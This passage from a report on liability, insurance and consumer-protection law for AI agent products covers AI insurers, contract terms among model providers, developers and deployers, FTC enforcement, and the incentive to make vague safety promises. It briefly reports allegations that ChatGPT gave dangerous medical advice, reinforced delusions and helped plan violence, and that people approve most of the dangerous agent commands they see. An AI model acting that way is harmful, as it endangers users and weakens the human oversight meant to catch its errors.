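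A smaller market does offer AI cover. Underwriters at Beazley ask structured questions about AI governance before they insure a company. Armilla AI covers up to $25 million per customer, and AIUC up to $50 million. In November, the insurer Cowbell announced a separate policy for US businesses that deploy agents, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). The policy covers cases outside standard cyber and general liability policies, where exclusions are spreading (Rosanes, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*, 2026).

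Human approval may also start to affect premiums. Snape (2026), in *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*, reports that the insurance broker Lockton has warned that insurers could assess and price autonomous transactions differently as human safeguards become less effective. Lockton has a commercial interest because it arranges insurance, but its warning fits the evidence that people approve most of the dangerous commands they see. A company that wants a lower premium for having people approve its agent's actions may have to show that those people catch errors.

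Before insurers can offer such discounts, they need to know which measures reduce claims. A 2025 survey by the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters in the London insurance market, found that insurers collect little data about how their customers use AI. Allen also discusses research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who concluded that cyber insurance did little to improve security. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, and their security requirements were shallow and poorly enforced.

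Allen replies that cyber insurers lacked shared incident data, auditable standards and a way to see inside their customers' systems. Independent records of an agent's actions would provide some of this. Two other insurance scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, are more optimistic and expect an AI insurance market to develop as the cyber market did. The cyber market took about 20 years to develop, so for now a demanding customer is probably more likely than an insurance discount to change what a developer builds.

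### When three companies share one agent

An agent product often involves a model provider, a product developer and a deployer, and each can leave a safeguard to the others. Staufer and colleagues found that platforms where customers build their own agents, including Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI's AgentKit, generally offered guardrails as optional modules and published little about built-in protection. For seven of the 13 business products in the Index, developers described ways to set up guardrails but no sandbox. They also tend to leave disclosure to customers.

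The platforms have a reasonable argument for this, because they don't know whether €500 is a large payment for a particular customer. But having every customer build the same control is wasteful. If 500 customers each spent €5,000 on a payment limit, the total would be €2.5 million, while the platform might build one for €300,000 (these numbers are invented too). The platform should build the limit and switch it on by default, and customers should set the amount.

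Standard contracts give providers little financial reason to do this work. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and Allen reports that other model providers offer comparable terms. A customer that pays €60,000 a year and loses €2 million could recover at most 3% of the loss. Providers protect customers against some intellectual property claims, but not against an agent sending a file to the wrong person.

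The deployer usually has to answer to the public for an agent's mistakes. When Air Canada's customer service chatbot invented a discount, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible. The case cost Air Canada only 812 Canadian dollars, but under the same principle, an agent's mistake with a large payment could be very expensive.

Customers can correct some of this in their contracts by naming one responsible company for each promise. The product developer should normally enforce the limits and supply an exportable log, since it controls the harness. The deployer should choose the permissions and approvers. The model provider should publish its test results and give notice before it changes the model version. The cap on the developer's liability for breaking a promise about its own controls should be much higher than a year's fees.

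Even large companies have trouble negotiating such terms with the few providers of frontier models. They probably have a better chance with product developers, because there are many more of them.

### How a published promise becomes a liability

A promise on a company's website can create legal risk even if it isn't in a contract. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. The Commission, which enforces the law, considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers and matters to their decisions, whether or not the company intended to deceive them. A company that advertises that a person approves every external email could face a case if its default setting lets the agent send them without approval, even if no email has done any harm.

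In August, the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 over an AI marketing service called "Active Listening". The firms had claimed that the service used an algorithm to capture and analyse people's conversations, according to National Law Review's *FTC to Require Cox Media Group, Two Other Firms to Pay* (2026), and the FTC alleged that their claims were false. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the FTC acts for misled businesses as well as consumers. This matters for agent products because so many of their customers are businesses.

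The other case involved Air AI, which advertised that its "conversational AI" could replace customer service staff. The FTC complaint was mostly about promises of earnings and refunds, not safety. The March 2026 settlement included an $18 million judgment, but the FTC suspended all but $50,000 of it because the company and its owners couldn't pay. For a startup with little money, the expected penalty may be too small to justify an expensive control.

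Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported for Axios that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. The subpoenas cover marketing materials and documents about security incidents and safeguards, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Axios story, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). With both, the FTC could compare what the companies advertised with what they did. The investigation has not established that either company misled anyone.

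State laws create a similar risk. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. The suits mainly concern ChatGPT as a chatbot. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the states allege ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions and helped people plan violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and will continue to add safeguards.

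One of the allegations could easily apply to an agent company. The states allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune. The courts have not yet ruled on this allegation. Agent companies make similar claims about testing when they advertise that outside experts have tested their products, and a plaintiff could ask what the experts tested and what they found.

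### Why vague promises can be safer for the company

A company can avoid breaking a promise by not making it. Vague wording also offers some protection, because US courts generally don't treat a boast as deceptive if it is too vague for a reasonable buyer to rely on. For example, "we take oversight seriously" is harder to disprove than "a person approves every external email", which a single unapproved email would show to be false.

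In another invented example, a company makes €200,000 a year in profit from a precise promise about approvals. Without better controls, it has a 20% chance of breaking the promise, which would cost it €2 million. Better controls would cost €150,000 a year and reduce that chance to 2%.

| What the company does | Profit from the promise | Cost of controls | Expected cost of breaking it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
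| Makes the precise promise without better controls | €200,000 | €0 | €400,000 | −€200,000 |
| Makes the precise promise and adds controls | €200,000 | €150,000 | €40,000 | +€10,000 |
| Makes a vague promise | €50,000 | €0 | €0 | +€50,000 |

Liability stops the company from making the precise promise carelessly, but the vague promise is still the most profitable. If customers refused to buy on a vague promise, it would no longer earn the company €50,000, and the most profitable choice would be to make the precise promise and keep it. Deception law therefore works much better when customers also insist on precise claims.

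The enforcement record mostly supports this. In 2025 the software company accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million over claims that its AI tool could make a website comply with accessibility guidelines, according to Mondaq's *The FTC enters new chapter in its approach to artificial intelligence* (2025). This claim was fairly easy to test because anyone can compare a website with published guidelines. But a company can't rely on vagueness alone. Iowa's attorney general attacks OpenAI for making the vague claim that ChatGPT is "safe". A true statement can also be deceptive if it leaves out something important, such as a setting that turns approvals off.

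Making fewer promises isn't always bad for customers. Anthropic's narrower statement about where Claude Code can write files is an example. Customers are harmed when a company removes a promise because it doesn't want to build the control needed to keep it, and they don't notice the change.

Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that structured requirements may be necessary. If every vendor had to answer the six questions on Nian and colleagues' Auditability Card, for example, a company couldn't hide the lack of a log by not mentioning it on its website. Regulators could also reduce penalties for companies that find and report their own violations. A firm that discovers tx-23 in its records, tells the affected client and fixes the gateway should pay a much smaller penalty than one that deleted the records.
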